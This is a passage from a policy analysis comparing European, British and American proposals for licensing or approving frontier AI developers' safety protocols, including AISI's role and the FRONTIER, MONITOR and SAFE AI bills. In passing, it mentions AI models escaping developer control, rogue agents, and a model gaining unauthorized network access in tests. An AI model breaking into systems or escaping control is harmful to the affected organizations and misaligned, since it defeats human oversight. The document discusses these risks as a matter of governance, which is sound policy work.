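Martino Lena makes the more basic criticism that developers decide what counts as safe, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing, yet nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. This somewhat overstates the problem, because signatories must record their key decisions and justify their choice of methods if the Office asks. But outsiders don't see those records, and different companies' choices are hard to compare. Lena proposes a public list of the types of choice involved, with each developer stating what it chose. This would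 help an approver ask why one company stopped testing at a point where its rivals continued.

The Office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about matters such as computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

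### Pressure from Washington

Most developers of the most capable models are American, and the Trump administration objects to European digital rules in general. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

The Commission told Soares that the Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers, which may simply be the best way to get information quickly. But the Office is not legally separate from the Commission, which also runs the EU's trade policy. The officials who would approve a large fine for OpenAI therefore have to worry that Washington might retaliate against European carmakers. No public evidence shows that trade concerns have changed a decision under the AI Act, though an outsider would struggle to detect a fine that the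 Commission quietly decided not to impose.

Before August, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet thought the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. European leaders hope for an easier relationship with the United States. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global rules with Congress, now that the Democrats have won both chambers.

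The US government could also limit what the Office reads. Under the Code, a developer may redact its report on a model where the national security laws it is subject to require it to. Washington could use such a law to hide the most alarming findings about an American model's cyber or biological abilities. The Office could still demand the redacted material under the Act, but the developer would have to disobey either the US government or the Office, and the Commission would have to decide whether to keep the model out of Europe.

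## British proposals: powers for the institute or a separate regulator

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Meanwhile, campaigners, researchers and two parliamentary committees have made their own proposals. They broadly agree that a British body should have power over frontier developers, but they agree less on whether AISI should hold that power or advise a new regulator that does.

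### From binding rules to the point of use

Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* reports that ministers, responding to a Commons committee's report on AI governance, agreed early on that Britain needed AI legislation and promised to consult on rules for the few organizations developing the most powerful systems. They also said they would put the institute on a statutory footing, though that alone would give it no power over developers.

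By April 2026 ministers sounded less keen. An MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use", with AISI building the evidence on risks. Under this approach, the financial regulator deals with a bank's AI and the medicines regulator with a hospital's. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI's findings would inform these regulators. This is sensible for banks and hospitals, but it does little about a model that helps someone break into company networks, because no sector regulator supervises that person.

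In a Lords debate on June 4, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer complained that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety", and put this down to a fear of impeding growth. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) answered that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

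Three weeks later, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own models. This is most of the argument for a regulator. But the measures he announced covered testing, cyber defense and incident response, and he did not propose letting anyone reject a developer's protocol.

### ControlAI's plan to turn AISI into the regulator

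ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants AISI itself to approve developers' safety plans. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes requiring a training license for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the same figure as in the EU AI Act. To get one, a developer would write a detailed plan for reducing the risks, including how it would shut down a system that became too dangerous. The plan would have to match the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. AISI would review the plan, and a developer whose plan failed could not lawfully start training.

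This proposal comes closer to protocol approval than any other British one, because AISI would judge the developer's plan before there was a model to test. AISI would also license large computing facilities and applications built on licensed models. A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown, so the same organization would be responsible for testing, approval, licensing and shutdowns.

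The difficulty with ControlAI's plan is its standard, which would prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their environments, lack a robust safety case, or improve or develop other AI. AI already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so AISI would have to refuse the company a license however good the rest of its protocol was, and would probably have to refuse every other frontier developer too. ControlAI might well be happy with that result. But if Parliament wants to ban this kind of development, it can do so directly, without having an expert body review safety plans that are bound to fail.

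ControlAI's draft *UK ASI Security Bill* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) would require the secretary of state to list "precursor skills" that indicate a system is getting close to superintelligence: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology. An elected minister would write this part of the standard and answer to Parliament for it, which is better than having the reviewers make up their own. However, the bill defines the cyber skill as independently gaining unauthorized access to a network, which seems to describe what GPT-6.2 Astra has already done in AISI's tests.

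Some of the thresholds also look wrong. A data center would need a license if it could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, which takes only about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that speed, it would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. AISI would therefore be licensing many university clusters and small cloud companies that could not train a frontier model in any useful time. But most of the training that worries ControlAI happens in the United States and China, where a British license would not apply.

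A single body still has an advantage. AISI already has the staff, and a team that finds a flaw in a developer's safeguards could act on it the same day. ControlAI's proposed regulator would be less independent than the proposal claims, because it would be under DSIT, the department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

### Proposals for a regulator beside AISI

In *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. Such a regulator sets broad goals and lets firms decide how to meet them. Britain's financial regulator works partly this way. It requires firms to act with "due skill, care and diligence" and can fine them for breaching that principle even if they broke no detailed rule.

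Under a principles-based approach to frontier AI, the developer would write its own protocol and the regulator would judge whether it achieved a goal, such as keeping the model's weights safe from well-funded thieves. A developer that fell short would presumably have to revise its protocol or pay a penalty. The principles would not need rewriting each time models improved. But a principle such as "adequate security" is vague, and someone with expertise has to decide what it means for a particular model, so a principles-based regulator depends even more on good staff than one that enforces a list of rules.

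The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, argued in July 2026 for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when it identified harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarizes the group's complaint that AISI has world-class technical capacity but is disconnected from regulatory action. Nobody in government is responsible for making developers fix the dangers AISI finds.

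The standard in this design is the set of release conditions, so the design is closer to release licensing than to protocol approval. A developer that did not meet the conditions could not release its model. But if the regulator required the same things of every release, such as a fresh test of the safeguards or secure storage for the weights, it would shape protocols without approving them, because developers would soon build those requirements in.

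Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on September 14. The committee, whose members come from both houses, called for an AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. It started from different concerns, with evidence about deepfaked sexual images, the profiling of prisoners and automated decisions about workers. It objected that large developers pass liability on to the companies that use their systems, although those companies are often less able to prevent harm.

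The committee wants the regulator to cover the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Its 20 recommendations include duties of due diligence for developers and the companies that deploy their systems (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*). Developers would therefore have to look for risks to people's rights and deal with them, or face sanctions. The regulator would judge their efforts against the rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy.

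AISI could give this regulator only limited help, because ministers took bias and discrimination out of its remit in 2025 and its expertise is in cyberattacks, dangerous biology and loss of control. A human rights regulator would need different experts for most of its work. If Parliament made one new body responsible for both human rights and catastrophic risk, discrimination cases would probably take up most of its time, because they already have victims and complainants, while a possible catastrophe has none until it is too late to prevent.

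### The business committee's ten gaps

The Commons business committee looked more directly at frontier AI. On October 13 it heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, with AISI and senior officials on the last panel (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). Five weeks later it published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British law. They fall into four groups:

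- **The standard.** Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- **Evidence.** The government has no statutory right of access to models. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, and developers need not supply evidence of safety before a release or report incidents. Whistleblowers have too little protection.
- **Control.** Developers face too few controls on training, containment and the internal use of unreleased models. No authority can restrict or halt a deployment, and there are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
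- **Consequences.** The rules on liability and redress are inadequate.

The committee makes recommendations on all ten gaps. Filling them would give British authorities nearly everything an approver needs, including the standard, the requirement that AISI, the US center and even the EU AI Office find hardest to meet. Developers would still write their own protocols, but they would have to produce evidence before a release. Someone independent would check that evidence, and an authority dissatisfied with the result could restrict or stop the deployment.

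The committee praises AISI but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept, with research institutions informing those decisions. This seems right, but ministers need not judge individual protocols themselves. They could set the acceptable level of risk in law and leave a regulator to decide whether a particular developer meets it.

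The committee also wants the government to protect AISI's talent and developers' voluntary cooperation, which have made the institute's work possible. A statutory right of access might weaken that cooperation, which is a good reason to give the right to a body other than AISI.

One of the five approaches the committee considers is a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Britain already imposes a similar duty on employers. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, they must protect people so far as is reasonably practicable, and an employer accused of a breach has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A similar burden of proof would suit AI because the developer holds most of the evidence. The duty could work without prior approval, since a developer would choose its own protocol and defend it in court if something went wrong. But a trial after a catastrophe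 would do little good, so the duty would work best alongside a review beforehand.

### The clause in the cyber bill

The proposal closest to legislation is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan told Parliament on October 12, when the bill was in the House of Lords, that ministers were considering how it could deal with AI cyberattacks and loss of control, for example by having organizations report near misses. Ministers tabled a new clause a week later.

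The government's supporters and critics describe the clause differently. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with details to be set in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse.

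Both descriptions could be accurate, since a government can ask for broad powers and intend to use them narrowly. The bill reaches foreign companies through its treatment of suppliers. Smith argues that if a British energy company or data center uses an AI model, the law could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. That would bring in OpenAI or Anthropic because of their customers, even if they had no office and trained no models in Britain. It could also bring in a Chinese developer whose open-weight model a British company has downloaded. It's hard to see how a regulator would make such a developer cooperate, though it could much more easily stop the company from using the model.

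The clause has two limits as a route to protocol approval. The bill is about the security of networks and essential services, so a developer whose model could help a member of the public make a pathogen would fall outside its purpose. The power Smith describes, to inspect a company and order tests, is also only for gathering evidence. It would meet the requirement for access, at least on paper, but it includes no standard that a protocol must meet and no decision to accept or reject one.

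Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last stage where Parliament could make substantial changes. She expected Monday, October 26 to be the only real chance to examine it. The complaint is fair, especially because so much depends on the secondary legislation, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend. Ministers could reply that they had promised something stronger two years earlier and that AI agents were already breaking into other organizations' systems.

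The amendments would also limit Britain's information sharing abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain). This covers the US center and the EU AI Office. It seems to leave out Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, which all belong to the network of testing institutes that Britain coordinates.

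Backbench MPs had wanted the same bill to let the government shut down AI systems in an emergency. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* sets out a "last-resort" power for the secretary of state, which according to Computer Weekly meant turning off data centers or AI systems that pose a significant risk. Eleven MPs supported the idea, and the government did not endorse it. The power would have been useful against a rogue agent running on British servers. It could not have switched off a model running abroad, though it might have cut off British access to it.

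### The directors' letter and the prime minister's answer

On November 29 de Zoete and Burnikell, AISI's directors, wrote to the prime minister, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also said that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They consider it highly uncertain how far this will go and whether AI could at some point build more capable AI with no human involvement.

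Andy Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it that afternoon. According to the transcript Byrne posted, Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He offered the four principles of his proposed Manchester Compact as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". He did not announce a bill, and would rather agree on international principles before legislating at home. He said the idea came partly from people at the leading labs, including Anthropic, who had told him that intervention was needed.

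Burnham's argument is reasonable, because if a British regulator refused an American or Chinese company's protocol, the company could carry on elsewhere. Shared principles would also spare developers from having to follow different rules in each country.

But Britain can pursue domestic measures and an international convention together. The business committee lists a convention as one of five approaches and says that none is sufficient alone. Britain could close several of the gaps without any foreign government's agreement, for example by protecting whistleblowers in London or requiring reports of incidents that affect British hospitals. Burnham's principles leave out the power to stop, which is the most important gap if the directors' fears are justified.

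AISI's directors had no decisions to make about any company, so they could tell the prime minister frankly in the letter that they doubted present methods of control. If they were also ruling on developers' protocols, a company they turned down could quote the letter in court as a sign that they had made up their minds in advance, which is a ground in English law for overturning an official decision. Their lawyers would probably have advised them to write more cautiously to avoid that risk.

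### Whether a separate regulator would need AISI's experts

A new regulator would need people who can find the weak step in a safety case, and most of the people in the British government who can do this work at AISI. Suppose, using made-up but plausible numbers, that ten developers each revise their protocol six times a year, and each review takes four specialists three weeks. That makes 60 reviews and 720 weeks of work, or about 16 full-time specialists. AISI could lend that many with difficulty, but the regulator would need more to test models, investigate incidents and defend its decisions in court.

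Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Recruiting a second team from the same small pool would raise salaries for everyone in it. It might also draw the best people away from AISI, if they preferred a job where developers had to follow their decisions.

The regulator could instead commission specific work from AISI, such as attacking a developer's safeguards for two weeks and reporting the results. It would then need only a small team of its own, probably six or eight good people, with enough expertise to ask for the right tests and to notice when a report doesn't support its conclusion. Without any such experts, the regulator would have to accept whatever AISI told it, so its decisions would not be independent of AISI in practice.

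Private evaluators could do some of the remaining work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help write the requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them. Their suggestion concerns government purchasing, but a regulator could also send routine checks to these firms and leave AISI the work that needs secret knowledge or unusual skill.

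Britain has separated similar jobs before. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, which killed 31 people, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended an accident investigator separate from the safety regulator, partly because the regulator's own decisions might be among the causes. Similarly, if AISI approved a protocol and later found that the model built under it was dangerous, its staff would be reporting their own mistake. If a separate regulator approved protocols, AISI could report the danger without embarrassment. The two bodies could also disagree in public, whereas disagreements inside one organization tend to stay private.

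### AISI's findings as evidence against a developer

Once a regulator exists, developers will want to know what happens to the information they give AISI, and they will probably be more guarded if AISI's reports can be used to fine them.

A firm rule that AISI never passes findings to the regulator would keep developers talking to it, but would leave the gap that the Ada Lovelace Institute criticises. If AISI had to report every finding, developers would treat it as part of the regulator, and separating the two would protect little. The law therefore needs a rule between these extremes. It might require AISI to refer only severe risks that the developer has not fixed within, say, two weeks.

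British courts have had to draw such a line for air accidents. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed during the Shoreham air show and killed 11 people. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines or prosecute pilots, interviewed the pilot and obtained film from cameras in the cockpit. The police asked for both, and in 2016 the High Court let them have the film but not the interviews, since people might be less candid with investigators if their answers could go to the police. Parliament could treat AISI's material in the same way, allowing disclosure of a recording of a model breaking into a test network but protecting an engineer's frank explanation of why the safeguards failed.

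Even with a recording, the developer's lawyers could challenge many points, including which version of the model AISI tested and its use of other AI models as markers. The findings could still be correct, but a court would want to know that AISI had tested the model the company released, and an AISI scientist would have to spend days explaining the method under cross-examination.

The regulator could avoid much of this by treating AISI's finding as a tip. It would use its own legal power to demand the released model, repeat the one test that mattered and keep a proper record of each step. That should not take long, since a few successful runs would be enough. It would be harder to act when AISI has found no particular failure but thinks the developer's evidence is too weak, because the regulator would have nothing to reproduce. The law would then have to put the burden of proof on the developer,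 so that the regulator could refuse any protocol the developer had not shown to be good enough.

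## American bills: FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety either, but its members have drafted far more than British ministers have. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, which were under consideration in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block a dangerous model. They differ on who examines the developer and what the examiner looks at.

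### Earlier plans

In 2024 Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, and three colleagues proposed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which never passed. It would have written the US center, then called the AI Safety Institute, into law and kept its standards voluntary. Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act is a newer, similar bill that would codify the center and provide for a study of whether to move it to another department. Neither bill would let anyone reject a developer's protocol.

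In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed going much further. Under their plan, the Energy Department would test advanced models, and a developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

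FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on June 4, 2026. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times what Congress gives it now, and bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The center would also license private auditors, called independent verification organizations. Each large developer would have to hire one to check that it followed its safety framework and that the framework was adequate, according to a bill summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

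Much of the criticism was about the draft overriding state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). LawAI, a legal research group, thought Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, but said a similar bill would be an excellent first step if it overrode fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

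In July the sponsors introduced FRONTIER, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as the core of the draft without its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. It would also have overridden fewer state laws than the draft. Trahan revised the bill in November, and according to Hashim and colleagues it would no longer override stronger state laws. Obernolte is still talking to her but has not formally signed on to the new version.

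### Commerce or Energy

Commerce is the convenient choice for a regulator because it already houses the center and the bureau that enforces export controls. The Energy Department has advantages that Commerce lacks, including national laboratories that have handled nuclear secrets for decades and computers large enough for demanding tests.

But American nuclear history isn't a clear argument for either department. Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Congress decided that one agency should not do both, abolished the commission and gave the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Commerce and Energy would each similarly have to promote and regulate AI. A separate agency would avoid that conflict, but it would need to recruit staff and build secure facilities before it could review anything.

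FRONTIER partly separates the two jobs inside Commerce. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives most of the work to a new under secretary for AI security, who would not have to turn NIST, an agency used to voluntary cooperation, into an enforcer. However, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, who, without protection from removal, would be as exposed to political pressure as the center's directors have been.

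### The same case under each bill

Suppose a developer the size of OpenAI writes a new safety protocol that allows it to release a model once the safeguards have blocked 300 consecutive attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Its latest model passes, and the company wants to release it in a month.

The weakness is in the protocol, because 300 trials without a failure are consistent with safeguards that fail about 1% of the time. The model passed every test the developer set, so a reviewer who only checked whether the company had followed its own rules would find nothing wrong.

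### FRONTIER: a private verifier judges the protocol

Under the July text, the case would go roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes its protocol, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework. The framework has to cover certain subjects, such as risk thresholds and the security of model weights, and meet minimum requirements that the under secretary sets. Nobody has to approve it. If the developer later makes a major change, it has 30 days afterward to publish a justification.
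2. The developer releases the model and publishes a report on its risk assessments by the same day.
3. A licensed verifier, hired by the developer, assesses whether the framework is adequate. It can see unredacted records and interview staff, and it must report at least every six months. A good verifier would notice that 300 trials are too few and recommend a stricter test.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the response is good enough. Within 30 days of getting the verifier's report, the developer sends the under secretary a summary that includes this opinion.

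The model could therefore be on sale for nearly six months before the verifier had to report on the rule that let it out.

It is also unclear what happens if the developer rejects the verifier's advice. The developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing access or leaving out a required report, but the list does not include failing to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The under secretary might be able to close this gap by regulation, because the July text calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Those rules may, however, be aimed at verifiers rather than developers.

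A developer does have to comply with its own published framework or face the same fine. But unlike Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, FRONTIER doesn't let a regulator send a developer's rules back for revision. Officials do approve verifiers' methods, since a would-be verifier must submit a plan and the under secretary must find every element of it adequate. Congress could turn this into protocol approval with a fairly short amendment that barred a developer from continuing to use a framework if its verifier found it inadequate and the under secretary agreed.

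#### The standard in FRONTIER

The July text of FRONTIER gives verifiers a criterion, although Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as having no binding federal safety standards. Verifiers assess whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways. These include help with weapons, cyberattacks without human oversight and escape from the developer's control.

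Weighing benefits against risks could permit a great deal of danger. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing 10,000 deaths, an average of 100 deaths a year. A developer that expected the model to save 200 lives a year through better medicine could claim that the model passed the test. Few people would accept a 1% yearly chance of a disaster on that scale. That chance is 100,000 times the probability in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, and for a disaster ten times as deadly.

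The definition is stricter than Google's framework about risks that a rival's model already poses. Under the July text, a developer can discount information that its model gives out only if the public can find it somewhere other than in an AI model of this general kind. It apparently could not do so just because a competitor's model gives out the same information.

#### Emergency orders

FRONTIER's strongest power would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

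The secretary would have to describe the danger, the restrictions, the criteria for lifting them and any fix that would remove the danger. A final order would also have to give the facts and reasons in writing. Anthropic got far less explanation in June. A provisional order would need only a preliminary basis, so the government could still act within hours.

The bill defines "imminent" more broadly than usual, to cover any "present or impending" catastrophic risk. In the imagined case, the secretary might argue that safeguards which could fail 1% of the time are a present risk, even with no sign of an attack. The secretary must consult the under secretary but can ignore the advice. If the secretary has published methods for assessing the danger, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. Otherwise it needs no technical assessment, which seems to give the secretary a perverse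 incentive not to publish any methods.

The bill also gives the states some independent power. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the verifiers' reports and could sue a developer for penalties, so a federal administration friendly to developers could not quietly ignore every violation. The administration could still block a state's suit by pursuing the violations first, because a state may not start a case over violations that the US attorney general is already pursuing. The states also have no part in emergency orders.

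### MONITOR: approval for each release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced MONITOR on December 3 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organizations would do the evaluation, as under FRONTIER.

In the imagined case, the developer could release its model in a month only if the regulator had approved it by then. A verifier that repeated the 300 trials would probably get the same clean result. One that attacked the safeguards harder might find the weakness, and the regulator could then refuse approval. The developer would fix this model, but it could keep the 300-trial rule and submit its next model with the same weakness. It would probably change the rule after a refusal or two, since it would lose weeks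 of sales each time.

Approval under MONITOR therefore depends on the model, and the bill affects protocols only indirectly. Requiring approval for release also would not, by itself, stop a developer from using the model internally. Schiff has shown interest in that problem. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), he called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require every company to have them.

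Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That roughly fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6, but under MONITOR there would be a formal decision and someone responsible for it.

### SAFE AI: officials inside the companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of SAFE AI on November 19, and a discussion draft followed in early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists the bill's basic elements as mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

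The draft goes well beyond this, according to Hashim and colleagues. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties, such as breaking into another company's systems.

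The evaluators could hear about the 300-trial rule while the developer was still writing it. If the government's standard required evidence that safeguards against biological misuse fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, 300 trials would be far too few. The secretary could then block the model even though it had passed the developer's test, and the developer would have to replace its rule with one that produced enough evidence.

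SAFE AI would also let the US center write some of the rules. The center could require a company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It could presumably also cap the share of a company's research that AI leads. This power is stronger than approving a protocol because officials would not have to wait for the developer to propose a limit.

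### Which officials approve what

None of the three bills appears to make an official's approval of the whole protocol a condition of operating. FRONTIER comes closest in what it reviews, since it requires a judgment on whether the framework is adequate, but a private firm makes that judgment and its conclusion may not bind the developer. SAFE AI comes closest in the power it gives officials, who could dictate parts of a protocol and block models that fell short. Under MONITOR, officials would approve only the models.

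| | FRONTIER (July text) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Under secretary for AI security, in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | The center and the commerce secretary |
| Object of review | The developer's framework and how it manages risk | Each advanced model | Each model, before internal use or release |
| Tester | Licensed private verifiers, hired by the developer | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
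| Power | Fines; emergency orders | Refusing approval for release | Blocking a release; emergency orders; limits on growth in capabilities |
| Appeal | Emergency orders can be set aside, limited or suspended | Not covered in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | Sponsors promise "due process" |
| Start date | Frameworks after one year; verifiers probably after 18 months or more | Not covered in the same comparison | Emergency orders almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months |

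### Delay

Hashim and colleagues say SAFE AI's biggest problem is time. Eighteen months is more than seven times the gap between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so developers would have released several new generations of models by the time evaluators arrived.

FRONTIER may be no faster. Under the July text, the under secretary has 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers must hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable license. If everyone used the full time allowed, the first verifier would start work about 18 months after the bill became law, plus the time it took to issue a license.

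The sponsors' answer is the emergency power, which Jacobs describes as a targeted authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This would help with a disaster in the first year, but the secretary would be using it before the evaluators were in place and probably before the standards were finished. Officials were in a similar position when they shut down Fable 5. Congress could put some parts into effect sooner. Incident reporting needs little more than an office to receive the reports, and the center already tests models from five developers by agreement.

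Licensing also delays the release itself. This complaint applies most to MONITOR, which requires a decision on each new model. If six developers each released five models a year, they would need 30 decisions a year, and a late decision would delay customers' access to useful products as well as criminals' access to dangerous ones.

### Capture

Under FRONTIER, developers would choose and pay the verifiers that judge them. A strict verifier might lose customers to a more lenient one.

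Fathom, an organization that promotes this model, answers that the bill holds companies and verifiers to one public standard, lets competing verifiers improve their methods and allows the government to revoke a verifier's license if its work proves inadequate. The July text also requires verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. These rules would remove the worst conflicts of interest. The threat of revocation is probably weaker than it looks, because a verifier could approve bad protocols for years before a catastrophe exposed one. Victims also could not sue the verifier for ordinary negligence, because the text makes licensed verifiers immune except for willful misconduct.

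Some safety groups want the government to have a larger role. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked Congress to have "the government, not AI companies," set binding standards, and to require independent audits (ARI (2026)). SAFE AI fits this request much better than FRONTIER does.

Government evaluators can be captured too, especially if they work beside the people they are judging. American bank regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between companies every year or so would reduce the problem, but they would lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes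 them useful.

### Smaller firms

FRONTIER would require a framework only from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a verifier. According to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, these thresholds would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape.

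This mostly answers the objection, but it may exempt too many developers. The bill covers only developers that meet both tests, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing would not need a framework, however dangerous its model. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

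Larger companies have their own complaints. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in the June draft. Developers have some reason to worry about trade secrets, because a verifier may see one company's methods and later work for a rival.

### Capacity

OpenAI has proposed that the center evaluate models before release, but that a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this requirement would be effective only to the extent that the center could keep up. The point applies equally to these bills. Under a licensing law without such a deadline, developers would have to wait if there were too few reviewers.

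SAFE AI would require the most from the government. Placing eight evaluators in each of six companies would take 48 people, more than the center's staff of about 30. The Institute for Progress estimates a cost of $350,000 a person, which comes to about $17 million a year, excluding computing. That is far beyond the center's present budget but well within the $100 million a year in the June draft, which would pay for about 285 people at the same rate. Finding enough good people would probably be harder than paying for them.

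Supporters of FRONTIER think private verifiers can hire and adapt faster. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) called them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" when defending the June draft. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes that the bill does not write detailed technical standards into law. The supporters may be right about speed, but the verifiers would still compete with the center and AISI for the same few experts. The July text at least provides for a yearly report to Congress on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

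### Prospects

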